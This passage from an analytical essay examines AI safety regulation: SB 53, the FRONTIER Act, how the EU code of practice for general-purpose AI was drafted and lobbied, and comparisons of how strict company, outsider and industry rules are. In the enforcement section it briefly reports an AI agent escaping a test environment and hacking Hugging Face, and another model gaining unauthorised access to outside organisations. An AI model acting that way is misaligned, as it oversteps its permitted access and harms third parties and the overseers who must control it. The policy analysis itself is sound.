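A company can satisfy a duty to keep its own promises by promising very little. Suppose one company promises to test its models every three months, another promises to test them "at appropriate intervals", and both then go four months without a test. Only the first has clearly violated its framework. Anthropic's late tests in 2024 had no legal consequences. Under SB 53 a similar delay might count as a violation, so a company's lawyers would have good reason to advise against committing to a specific interval.

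An early dispute under SB 53 was about this kind of wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It called the passage ambiguous and said the safeguards applied only if a model could also act on its own over long periods.

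A maximum fine of $1 million is tiny for a company with billions in revenue, so it gives the company little reason to keep its promises, but also little reason to weaken them. The FRONTIER Act's fines of up to $1 million a day would make both incentives much stronger. Raising fines without also setting minimum content could therefore lead companies to write vaguer frameworks.

#### Minimum content

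Requiring minimum content sets a minimum standard only if the rules specify how demanding that content must be. A company can cover the topics that SB 53 requires in empty phrases. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department go further, for instance by requiring tests at least every six months, but it obliges the department only to address a list of topics much like the one in SB 53, so the officials who write the regulations would decide how demanding the minimum is.

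Even if the state set a high minimum standard, companies could still be vague about what they would do beyond it. They might drop their precise voluntary commitments, because these create extra legal risk. A regulator could reduce this problem by treating a small, promptly reported breach of a voluntary commitment more leniently than a breach of the minimum standard.

#### Outside audit

Khan objects to OpenAI's proposal because an auditor who checks only compliance will pass a company whose promises are vague. Under the proposal, the developer would write the framework, report on it and decide what to withhold, and the yearly audit would test compliance with the developer's own framework. Khan wants the law to specify what each report must contain, require the company to file a confidential full version, and name someone to settle disputes over redactions. The FRONTIER Act includes versions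 of all three.

The bill's licensed evaluators would also judge whether the framework is good enough, which is a harder question. Their test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and it could permit a lot of risk. A model with a one in ten chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster would pass if its expected benefits exceeded $100 billion, even if most of those benefits went to people other than the victims. The bill also sets no fine for a company that answers the evaluator on time but doesn't make a recommended correction. Instead, it relies mainly on the threat of an emergency order and on publicity, since the company must publish a redacted copy of the evaluator's report.

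Evaluators have their own incentives. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, predicting that auditors under Anthropic's draft would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". A regulatory market without licences obviously runs this risk, and Clark himself, in an article with Hadfield, proposed that the government license and audit the private regulators. Under the FRONTIER Act, an evaluator would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the company had failed to act. But the bill would also shield licensed evaluators from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which removes one reason to be careful.

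The bill demands that evaluators be independent of the AI industry, but it isn't obvious how they can be when their only clients are a handful of AI companies. A levy on the companies, with the department assigning the evaluators, would largely solve this. Access matters too. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the principles in Amodei's November essay, which include evaluators who work inside the companies with access like an employee's. Such evaluators could learn enough to challenge a company's account of its own systems, provided that someone other than the company paid them.

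#### Separate money for standards and tests

The Council on Foreign Relations wants to separate three jobs that one body might otherwise do: specifying what "safe" and "tested" mean, building shared testing equipment, and evaluating models. Funding for the specifications would come only from outside the industry, unlike at FINRA, where the industry pays. The companies could pay for the equipment, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering association that already produces shared benchmarks.

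Audits and minimum content both depend on somebody setting the minimum well, and the proposal addresses that weakness. If the companies paid for that work, they could press for a low minimum and then honestly comply with it. Under the proposal, though, the people writing the specifications would still depend on the companies for information.

Companies could also influence the specifications by choosing which tests to fund. If they pay for excellent tests of hacking skill but none of whether a model deceives its overseers, the people writing the standard will find it much easier to set a limit on hacking than on deception. Letting those people decide which tests the industry's money builds would remove some of this influence and keep most of the benefit of the money.

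## How outside experts drafted the EU code for general-purpose AI

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the closest thing so far to a trial of having outsiders write the rules for frontier AI. Thirteen appointed experts decided its wording, and the companies then chose whether to sign it.

### Thirteen drafters

The AI Act did not require outside experts to draft the code. Article 56 tells the AI Office to encourage codes of practice and lets it invite the makers of general-purpose models to help write them. Civil society, academics and independent experts "may support the process". A reader in 2024 might have expected the companies to write the code with some outside advice. The legal scholar Martin Ebers writes in Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025) that the AI Office first planned to draft the code in private and changed course after criticism.

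In September 2024 the European Commission appointed thirteen chairs and vice-chairs to lead four working groups. Four of the thirteen handled transparency and copyright, which concern nearly all general-purpose models. The other nine handled the few models powerful enough to pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk. These nine included Yoshua Bengio, Markus Anderljung of GovAI, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. According to *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024), the AI Office selected the chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise, experience and independence, "including absence of financial interests".

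About 1,000 stakeholders signed up to take part, including national officials and foreign observers. They could comment in writing on each draft and attend working group meetings. Companies that make general-purpose models also had separate workshops with the chairs. An opening consultation drew 427 submissions, and a survey on the first draft drew 354.

The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. They missed the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025 for the final text by ten weeks. They had little time between drafts, and in December they warned that they "simply may not have addressed" some unchanged passages yet, so the survival of a provision from one draft to the next did not necessarily mean they had considered the objections to it and decided to keep it.

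### What changed from draft to draft

| | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Listed as a systemic risk | Listed as a systemic risk | Moved to a list for "potential consideration" | An example to consider when looking for further risks |
| Outside testing before release | "Sufficient independent expert testing" | A commitment on external risk assessment | Companies must obtain an external assessment | Required, with two exceptions |
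| Data sets from third parties | "Reasonable copyright due diligence" | "Copyright due diligence" | "Reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" | No separate measure |

#### Discrimination and other rights

*First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) would have had companies treat six things as systemic risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, automated AI research, mass manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. The second draft added a weaker category of additional risks for companies to consider, which included most harms to fundamental rights, but kept discrimination on the main list.

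Google and Microsoft then asked for discrimination to be put in the weaker category. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and Germany's LobbyControl, obtained the confidential papers in which the companies made this request to EU governments. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that the two companies used identical wording. The third draft made the change they had requested.

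The matching words are good evidence that the companies coordinated, but weaker evidence that the papers caused the change, because there was also a respectable legal argument for it. The Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Discrimination arguably falls outside that definition, since a small, old model can reject women's job applications as unfairly as a new one. But the same definition counts effects on fundamental rights, so the drafters could have defended either choice. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a rights organisation that took part, objected that the third draft left companies to decide which rights harms were foreseeable. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission's Henna Virkkunen with similar concerns.

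The critics got some of what they wanted in the final text. Companies must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They must also follow a set process to look for others, taking fundamental rights into account. A company therefore has to look for discrimination, but it decides whether what it finds is serious enough to count as systemic.

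Automated AI research also came off the main list, although companies must still consider a model's ability to do it. The omission looks worse in hindsight, because in October 2026 the European Commission called a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss loss-of-control incidents and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors.

#### Outside testing

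The chairs' first draft included outside testing but left several questions open, such as who would count as a suitable evaluator in such a young industry. By the third draft, companies had to obtain an external assessment, including tests of the model, before putting a model on the market. A non-profit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies resisted.

The final text kept the requirement but excuses a company if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already passed assessment, or if the company searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could become a loophole while evaluators are scarce, though a company that uses it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The outsiders' demand on this point became more definite during drafting, despite the companies' objections.

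#### Copyright

The same representative said the resistance to outside testing was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". Google and Microsoft complained that the early drafts would make them prove they had complied, reversing the usual burden of proof. BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, called copyright the "make or break" chapter.

The companies got much of what they asked for on training data. In March the drafters reduced the duty to investigate third-party data sets to a duty to make reasonable efforts, and by July they had removed it. The code also does not require companies to disclose every copyrighted title they used, which Nina George of the European Writers' Council had wanted because authors otherwise could not tell whether to complain.

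Corporate Europe Observatory oversimplifies when it describes a general slide from obligations to encouragements. The first draft already used the word "reasonable" and only encouraged companies to ask their data suppliers about copyright. The group also says that the third draft replaced a ban on infringing uses of a model with reasonable efforts, but according to Ebers, that draft asked for both the efforts and a ban in the company's terms of use. The final text went further on outputs and requires technical safeguards to stop a model from unlawfully reproducing protected works. Rightsholders gained some protection against copying by the finished model but learned little about what it was trained on.

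The public also lost some access to safety information. Under the first draft, companies would have published their safety frameworks and their reports on individual models, with sensitive parts removed. The final text requires only summaries, and only where publication is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. The AI Office still receives the full documents, so the change affects outside critics more than the regulator.

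### Who had access to the drafters

Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers. It was right about the numbers. The AI Office had approved nearly 400 organisations to take part, and only a few dozen were invited to the provider workshops. Fifteen of those were American companies.

The other 350 or so organisations had much less chance to argue. In the larger meetings, participants submitted questions beforehand through an online tool and voted for their favourites, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. Participants could not unmute themselves or write in a chat, but they could react with emojis. Sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that they never received the promised minutes of the provider workshops. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council had no list of participants, so she wrote down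 names from the screen and looked people up afterwards to find allies.

Civil society had its own workshop only after the third draft. By then, according to van der Geest, the organisers said that only minor changes were possible. Some groups, including Reporters Without Borders, walked out. Others feared the code would be even weaker without them.

*Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the Commission denied that technology companies had better access. This denial is hard to reconcile with the provider workshops mentioned in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). A better defence is that drafters needed to hear from engineers whether a test was feasible, which justifies holding the workshops but not withholding the minutes.

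Access may have been most unequal at the end of the drafting. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, wrote in June that the Commission had met privately with a few leading American companies and shown the latest text only to them. Their opinion article does not name its sources, though Nemitz had been a senior Commission official until that year. The chairs published no draft between March and July, so other participants could not comment on the last four months of changes.

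The two campaign groups complained to the European Ombudsman about two of the three contractors that helped the AI Office run the process. They said that Wavestone and Intellera had a commercial interest in the rules and that the Commission should have rejected them. Wavestone, a French consultancy, had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Intellera, an Italian consultancy, belonged to Accenture, which sells AI services with several model makers. The third contractor, CEPS, was a Brussels think tank whose paying members included Google, Meta and Microsoft.

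Insiders said the consultants organised meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments. The chairs had hundreds of submissions and a few weeks per draft, so a summary could determine which arguments they noticed. No evidence has emerged that the consultants slanted any summaries. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted, said that such ties were not automatically a conflict of interest but could be politically problematic.

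Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl campaign against corporate influence, and many of their interviewees were anonymous. The lobbying papers are their strongest evidence, because anyone can compare the requests with the next draft. That comparison shows companies won on discrimination and training data, and mostly lost on outside testing.

### Did the experts go beyond the law?

Meta called the second draft of the code "regulatory overreach", and Google and Microsoft told EU governments that it went beyond the AI Act. The US government told the Commission in a letter that the code was too burdensome.

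Ebers reached a similar conclusion on legal grounds. The Act requires companies to test their most powerful models by trying to make them misbehave, and its preamble mentions "internal or independent external testing". He read this as giving companies a choice, which a code removes if it makes external testing compulsory. He also found no basis in the Act for making a company check whether data it gets from others was collected by a crawler that followed robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages to leave alone. Such duties might be sensible, but he thought a code should explain the law's requirements without adding to them.

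Ebers also objected to the procedure. An EU regulation governs how standards bodies write harmonised standards, but the code's drafters had only the few sentences of Article 56 to guide them. He complained that many drafters had no legal training or experience with standards, that standards experts had no meaningful role, and that neither Parliament nor the member states had any real say.

Part of this is overstated. The second draft lists meetings with the European Parliament and with the AI Board, which represents the member states, and a European Commission timeline dates one meeting with each to December 2024. The copyright and transparency group included two law professors, Alexander Peukert and Céline Castets-Renard. But Parliament was only briefed and could not vote on the code or amend it. Standards bodies were hardly a ready alternative, since work on standards for general-purpose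 models had barely begun.

The European Commission (2026) maintains that the code "further specifies" what the Act requires. Its choice of procedure also weakened the objection. Ebers had assumed that the Commission would approve the code through an implementing act, a kind of executive decision that cannot add to legislation. In August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board instead judged the code adequate and left it voluntary, so a company that thought a measure went too far could refuse to sign. The objection would become stronger again if officials came to treat the code as the only acceptable way to obey the law.

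### What signing gives a company

Under Articles 53 and 55 of the Act, a company "may rely on codes of practice" to show that it meets its duties until a harmonised standard exists. A company that does not follow an approved code or a standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". The Act grants a presumption of conformity only to companies that follow a harmonised standard, though Ebers wrote that the code would bring one too. Under Article 101, when the Commission sets a fine, it must also take into account commitments the company made under a code.

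Signing therefore gives a company a known way to show compliance and possibly a smaller fine, but no immunity. The Commission has said that companies that do not sign may receive more requests for information, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply.

Most of the leading Western developers, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, signed the whole code. Google signed but warned that the AI Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe. No Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

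Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainties and included measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". But according to Nemitz and Oueslati, Meta had already announced in February, before the third draft, that it would not sign. Corporate Europe Observatory says Meta's position was that it would not sign without significant changes. Later versions included several changes that companies wanted, and Meta still refused. Either the changes were too small or Meta had reasons that no redrafting could have addressed. One such reason could be to show support for an American government hostile to European regulation, a motive that Nemitz and Oueslati attribute to American companies generally.

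Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter. It said it supported AI safety but that the copyright provisions were "clearly over-reach" and other parts were harmful to innovation. It must show another way that it meets the Act's duties on copyright and transparency.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The companies' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

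The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model makers, discusses them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He infers that the office expects companies either to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters another way. If he is right, the office already judges companies by the code even if they rejected it, as Ebers feared.

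Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the office asked some of the most advanced developers how they prevent the theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, because they had either not published the summary of training data that the Act requires or not answered earlier informal questions. The office thus questioned the most companies about copyright, the subject on which companies had fought hardest over the wording.

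The harder cases concern two signatories. An OpenAI agent had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September a Commission spokesman told AI companies to "get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By mid-October the Commission was investigating both companies, according to a Euronews report cited in *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026). The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests.

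Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. It excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. This exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but nobody had intended to test these models on other people's computers. The AI Office can point to Article 55, which requires developers of the most powerful models to reduce systemic risks that "may stem from the development" of a model as well as from its sale or use.

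For signatories, the code is clearer because it covers a model's whole life, including development. But the Commission fines companies for breaching the Act, not the code. If the lawyers are right, a company could sign the code and then break a commitment in it without being fined. Enforcing the parts of the code that apply before release may therefore depend on whether the experts went beyond the law.

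### Writing rules that companies can refuse

The chairs controlled the wording, but the Commission needed companies to sign the code. Nemitz and Oueslati complain that some in the EU judged the code's success by whether big technology companies signed it, which made it useful for those companies to threaten not to sign. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that without the companies the code would be "a joke", so the drafters had to give them "enough to get them to sign".

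How much the drafters can demand depends on what a company would spend to prove its compliance another way. Suppose that would cost €10 million and following the code would cost €8 million, so the company signs. If the drafters add outside testing that costs €3 million, the code becomes more expensive than the alternative. The company then refuses to sign, and the drafters may also lose its commitment to everything else in the code. They can add only €2 million of extra demands. If the AI Office examined non-signatories so closely that the other route cost €15 million, the drafters could add €7 million.

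In early 2025 nobody knew how closely the AI Office would examine a company that refused to sign. Enforcement was more than a year away, and Virkkunen was promising that the code would not create "any extra burden", so a company could reasonably have expected few consequences for refusing. The same thirteen people might have been able to keep a stricter text if the Commission had announced beforehand what it would demand of non-signatories. Its enforcement record will affect the next revision because companies will then know how refusing to sign affected Meta.

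Dividing the code into chapters that companies could sign separately also helped. xAI objected to the copyright rules but signed the safety chapter, and it might have signed nothing if the code had been a single document. But separate chapters also let a company skip whichever one would constrain it most.

Nemitz and Oueslati suggest a more forceful remedy, in which the Commission could use Article 56 to give a stricter code general validity across the EU without waiting for signatures. Companies would then gain much less by threatening not to sign. But this would also revive Ebers's objection, because the Commission would be giving official force to additions to the law that experts had written and neither Parliament nor the companies had accepted. The stricter code would be easiest to defend in court where it stayed close to the Act, and the Commission would need to ask legislators for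 anything more.

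## Whose rules are stricter

Outsiders' rules usually require more than companies' rules, both in AI and in older industries, but the difference is moderate and depends a good deal on what one counts. Comparison is difficult because one set of rules can be stricter than another on some subjects and laxer on others. The final text of the EU code, for example, has a firmer requirement for outside testing than the first draft but drops a duty to investigate third-party data sets.

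### Breadth, specificity, discretion and cost

A rule's breadth is the number of harms it covers, and its specificity is how exactly it describes what a company must do. Discretion is the room it leaves for the company's judgement. Its burden is what the company must spend or give up to comply. An author can be demanding on one of these and lenient on the others. "Test every model for all serious risks, as appropriate" is broad but requires almost nothing. "Never release a model that gives working instructions for nerve gas" is narrow but hard to evade.

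The limits in the framework that xAI published in August 2025 are precise but not very demanding. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), xAI set two numerical limits, while the other four companies in the comparison mostly describe theirs in words. An xAI model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. A model that lied in 49 per cent of the tests would still meet the second limit, and xAI did not tie either limit to a particular safeguard.

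Cost is the hardest of the four to compare because it isn't in the text of the rules. A one-sentence rule requiring a month of outside testing before each release could cost a company more than fifty pages of record-keeping rules would. None of the comparisons below includes an estimate of what the rules cost, so at best they show cost indirectly.

### Ethics documents from 2016 to 2019

Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors*, directly compared documents written by the three sectors. They collected 112 codes, statements of principle and policy strategies from 25 countries, all available in English. The latest dates from July 2019, four years before the first company safety framework, so the material is now mainly of historical interest. Two people read each document and scored it on 25 topics, such as privacy and unemployment, giving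 0 if a topic was absent, 1 for a passing mention and 2 for a substantive discussion.

| | Governments | Non-governmental groups | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 54 | 32 | 26 |
| Topics covered, out of 25 | 16.6 | 15.5 | 12 |
| Average score per topic, from 0 to 2 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.76 |
| Average length in pages | 39 | 46 | 14 |

Company documents covered, on average, 3.5 fewer topics than those of non-governmental groups. The gap is roughly one standard deviation, a measure of how much documents vary around the average. If the counts followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen non-governmental document would cover more topics than a randomly chosen company document about three times in four. The difference was substantial, but many company documents still covered more topics than many non-governmental ones.

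Companies covered fewer topics than the other groups but wrote about them in about as much depth. The gap in average depth arises mostly because an absent topic scores 0, which lowers the average of anyone who covers few topics. When Schiff and colleagues counted only the topics a document discussed, all three groups averaged between 1.5 and 1.63.

Companies gave relatively more weight to problems that engineers can try to fix, such as bias, while non-governmental groups wrote more about accountability, misuse and misinformation. This fits the argument that regulated companies overlook harms that would be awkward for them. But governments had a slant too, towards jobs and economic growth.

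Length may explain part of the gap in breadth. Company documents covered about six topics in every seven pages and non-governmental ones about one topic in every three pages, so longer company documents might have covered as many topics. Documents that more people helped write also tended to be broader, and companies mostly wrote theirs in private, so the number of people involved may matter as well as who employs them. The scores also measure what a document discusses rather than what it requires, so a document could cover all 25 topics and forbid nothing.

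### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

Safety frameworks are a better test because they contain promises. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The researchers worked at SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies' risk management, and adapted the criteria from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A framework could score from 0 to 100 per cent on each criterion. "We may consider" scored lower than "we will", so the scores reflect both how specific a commitment is and how much discretion it leaves the company.

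The median framework scored 18 per cent. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34 per cent, though the company has since replaced that version, and Cohere's scored lowest, at 8 per cent. The table shows the five highest scorers, with all figures in per cent.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | G42 | Meta | Google DeepMind | Median of all twelve | Best practices of all twelve combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
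| Overall | 34 | 33 | 24 | 21 | 20 | 18 | 54 |
| Identifying risks | 26 | 32 | 17 | 23 | 22 | 16 | 47 |
| Analysing risks | 21 | 28 | 18 | 27 | 21 | 17 | 39 |
| Treating risks | 41 | 38 | 24 | 20 | 27 | 21 | 54 |
| Governance | 49 | 35 | 38 | 15 | 12 | 20 | 75 |

Google DeepMind was the only company whose framework covered all four risk areas that the researchers suggested: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and automated AI research. But it came only fifth, partly because phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary" left the company a lot of discretion.

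Companies can also keep discretion by making their rules depend on what their rivals do. Meta's strictest level applies only if a model would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible. A model with a dangerous skill would therefore fall under the rule if it were the first, but might not if a competitor had already released something similar. If several companies write their rules this way, one company's lower standards can lower everyone else's.

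#### What a company could reach by copying

The last column of the table shows what a company would score if it copied the best existing promise on every criterion. Suppose there are only two criteria, weighted equally. Company A scores 90 for its independent safety committee and 10 for its definition of acceptable risk, an average of 50. Company B scores 10 and 50, an average of 30. A company that copied A's committee and B's definition would score 90 and 50, an average of 70, which is higher than either company's average.

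Across all twelve companies and 65 criteria, the same calculation gives 54 per cent. At least one company has already made each of the promises behind that figure, so it is hard to argue that no company could. But 16 of the 65 highest scores came from companies outside the five leading developers, and it is easier for a company to promise safeguards for a dangerous model if it is not about to build one.

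The ceiling is probably also a little too high, because taking the best of twelve scores on each criterion favours scores that are too high by mistake. Suppose all twelve frameworks were equally good, and a scorer who was unsure between 10 and 25 per cent picked one at random for each framework on every criterion. Each company would average about 17.5 per cent, but the ceiling would be almost exactly 25. Errors of that size could explain only a small part of the difference between 18 and 54.

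The size of the gap varies by area. In governance, the median is 20 per cent and the ceiling is 75. Banks and airlines have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades, so AI companies without them are probably unwilling or haven't yet set them up. In risk analysis, the ceiling is only 39 per cent, so the companies may not know how to do better, and an outsider would face the same problem.

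### The EU code beside company frameworks

Companies wrote the twelve frameworks, so the scores don't show whether outsiders would have been stricter. The EU code is a more direct comparison, and it is broader than the companies' frameworks. It requires companies to cover four risks and look for others. Nine of the twelve companies monitored two to four risk areas, which they chose themselves. Nine also scored zero on looking for unknown risks, and the other three scored at most 10 per cent.

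The code is also more specific about acceptable risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, signatories must set clear, measurable thresholds for each risk, justify them, and add a safety margin in case their estimates are wrong. In its May 2025 framework, Anthropic described its thresholds in words and admitted it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". OpenAI and Google DeepMind also relied mainly on descriptions, and neither fully explained how it had chosen its thresholds. The institute found no published framework from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba.

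However, the code, though written by outsiders, lets each company set the level of its own thresholds. A signatory could choose an exact figure that was far too permissive, although it would have to defend that figure to the AI Office, which is more than xAI had to do for its 49 per cent.

The code also leaves less discretion over outside assessment, which it requires with two exceptions. No company scored above 25 per cent for letting outsiders vet or contribute to its test methods. But the companies' wording on stopping work was sometimes at least as severe. Meta labels its highest level "stop development", and OpenAI's framework provides for a halt at its highest level. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the code requires immediate corrective action when a risk is unacceptable, which could mean a halt or something milder.

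On most of these points, the outsiders' text is stricter. It is only one text, however, and Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues observe in *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) that proposals such as the EU code build indirectly on both company frameworks and international risk standards. Outsiders working alone in 2022, before any company had published a framework, might have produced a weaker text.

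### Environmental labels

When an industry has many rival sets of rules, researchers can compare more than one or two. Darnall, Ji and Potoski (2017), in *The institutional design of ecolabels*, studied 189 ecolabels, the seals that tell shoppers a product is better for the environment. Industry associations sponsored some of the labels, governments sponsored others, and independent bodies, such as environmental groups, sponsored the rest. Managers of the labels answered yes-or-no questions about the labels' rules.

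| Share of labels with each rule | Government (31) | Independent (117) | Industry (41) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies must supply performance data | 90% | 79% | 93% |
| Sponsor assesses environmental or social effects | 71% | 70% | 46% |
| Products must improve over time | 61% | 62% | 44% |
| Third party must audit | 68% | 64% | 49% |
| Third party must certify | 55% | 68% | 54% |
| Corrective action reports | 65% | 80% | 68% |
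| Assessments or audits made public | 36% | 38% | 24% |

Adding up each column shows that independent labels had an average of 4.6 of the seven rules, government labels 4.5 and industry labels 3.8. By this count, government labels had almost as many rules as independent ones, though Darnall and colleagues describe them as closer to industry labels.

Independent labels were clearly ahead of industry labels on four rules: assessing effects, improvement over time, third-party audits, and third-party certification. The differences on corrective action and public reports could be due to chance. Industry labels led only on supplying data, and the evidence for that lead is weaker. Supplying data probably costs a manufacturer less than improving its product every few years, so industry sponsors may have been most demanding where complying cost their members least.

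The survey recorded whether a rule existed but not how strict it was. A label that requires a 1 per cent improvement counts the same as one that requires 50 per cent. Only 54 per cent of eligible labels are in the sample, and industry labels are underrepresented. Darnall and colleagues suspect that industry sponsors with weak rules did not respond, in which case the true gap is wider. But they did not adjust for the type of product. If industry sponsors concentrate on products that are harder to clean up, some of the gap comes from the products rather than the sponsors.

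Looking at a single industry reduces that problem. *Noisy Ecolabels and the Provision of Public Goods* describes 51 agricultural labels and treats strictness and public benefit as separate qualities, because a strict label might mainly protect something only its buyers care about. The industry-sponsored labels in agriculture are not concentrated among the lax ones. Overall, industry-sponsored rules seem to be laxer, with exceptions, so reading the rules is a better way to judge their strictness than checking who sponsored them.

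### Two standards for the same forests

After governments failed to agree on a binding forest treaty at the 1992 Rio Earth Summit, leading environmental groups turned to certification instead (Cashore, Auld and colleagues, 2007, *Can non-state governance 'ratchet up' global environmental standards?*). The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) followed in 1993, and the American Forest and Paper Association soon launched a rival, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI). Both certify how American landowners manage their forests, so differences between products cannot explain differences between their rules.

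The FSC is only partly an outsider, because it divides votes equally among environmental, social and economic chambers, and timber companies can vote in the economic one. But campaigners had far more say in the FSC than in the early SFI, which the industry association ran.

Comparing the two fairly requires criteria that both sides accept. Meridian Institute's *Comparative Analysis of the Forest Stewardship Council and Sustainable Forestry Initiative Certification* came close, because the FSC's American branch, the SFI and the retailer Home Depot all sponsored it. It concluded that the SFI, the industry's programme, might not address the full range of environmental and social concerns. That finding carries more weight than the opinion of the Sierra Club, an environmental campaign group that still considered the FSC superior after the SFI announced new standards for 2022. The Sierra Club may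 well be right, but it would probably have favoured the environmentalists' scheme whatever the standards were.

The SFI later became independent of the industry association and adopted a three-part structure like the FSC's. *A Multi-Level Approach for Assessing the Trends and Impacts of Forest Certification* (Kadam, 2022) found that changes in the SFI's standards corresponded to this change in control. This evidence is unusually useful because the scheme and the industry stayed the same while the people writing the rules changed. However, buyers' expectations and the FSC's own rules were changing over the same years, and could also have influenced the SFI's standards.

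Kadam compared the two schemes' general principles and criteria and found that both schemes had moved closer to international agreements on forestry. Standards with similar principles can still have very different requirements. Two standards may both require loggers to protect streams, but one might require an uncut strip 10 metres wide and the other 50. *Setting the Bar* (McDermott, Cashore and Kanowski, 2009) warns that studies of broad goals miss these specifics, which determine what happens in the forest.

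The FSC's extra strictness also depends partly on how auditors interpret its standard. According to *Comparing Forest Certification Standards in the U.S., Part I*, the FSC's auditors in the American South decide how many trees a landowner must leave standing, and they often reach a result similar to the SFI's. In natural forests in the Pacific Northwest, owners who wait longer between harvests leave 10 to 15 per cent. An AI rule that requires "adequate safeguards" would have the same weakness, because its strictness would partly depend on who interprets it.

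### Reasons to distrust the gap

Outsiders wrote the criteria for judging the rules as well as many of the rules themselves. Stelling and colleagues based their criteria on a framework from SaferAI, their own organisation. SaferAI also helped G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, write its framework, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, and G42 did not beat Anthropic or OpenAI, so there is no sign of blatant favouritism. But a group will naturally give high marks to practices it has recommended. In his talk *The EU Code of Practice*, SaferAI's Siméon Campos said the code had largely improved on his group's framework. If scored on the 65 criteria, the code would probably do well partly because it has so much in common with them.

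The choice of scoring criteria can reverse a ranking. Stelling and colleagues put Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind, by 21 per cent to 20. AI Lab Watch, another outside scorecard, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5, because it covered safety work more broadly, not just the text of the frameworks. Criteria written by industry might give more credit for technical feasibility or low cost. The gap in strictness between outsiders' rules and companies' rules would be more convincing if it held under different criteria.

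Competition between rule-writers can also shrink the gap. Suppose an industry left alone would write a rule worth 20 points, but campaigners publish a rival rule worth 60 and the industry raises its own to 45 to avoid looking bad. A later researcher would measure a gap of 15 points, although the campaigners' rule was 40 points stricter than the one the industry would otherwise have written. Kadam's suggestion that the FSC may have influenced the ecological content of other schemes is consistent with this effect. Outsiders who need companies to sign up may also soften their rules, as the EU code's drafters did, which would narrow the gap further.

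Comparing the texts of rules also doesn't show whether the rules are followed, or whose are closer to the right level of strictness. In the simple model of delegation described earlier, a company writes every rule too weak by a fixed amount and an outsider who knows nothing gets the average right, so the average gap equals the company's bias. But outsiders may be too strict. A gap of 0.3 could mean that companies are 0.3 too lax, or that companies are 0.15 too lax and outsiders 0.15 too strict.

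### A fairer test

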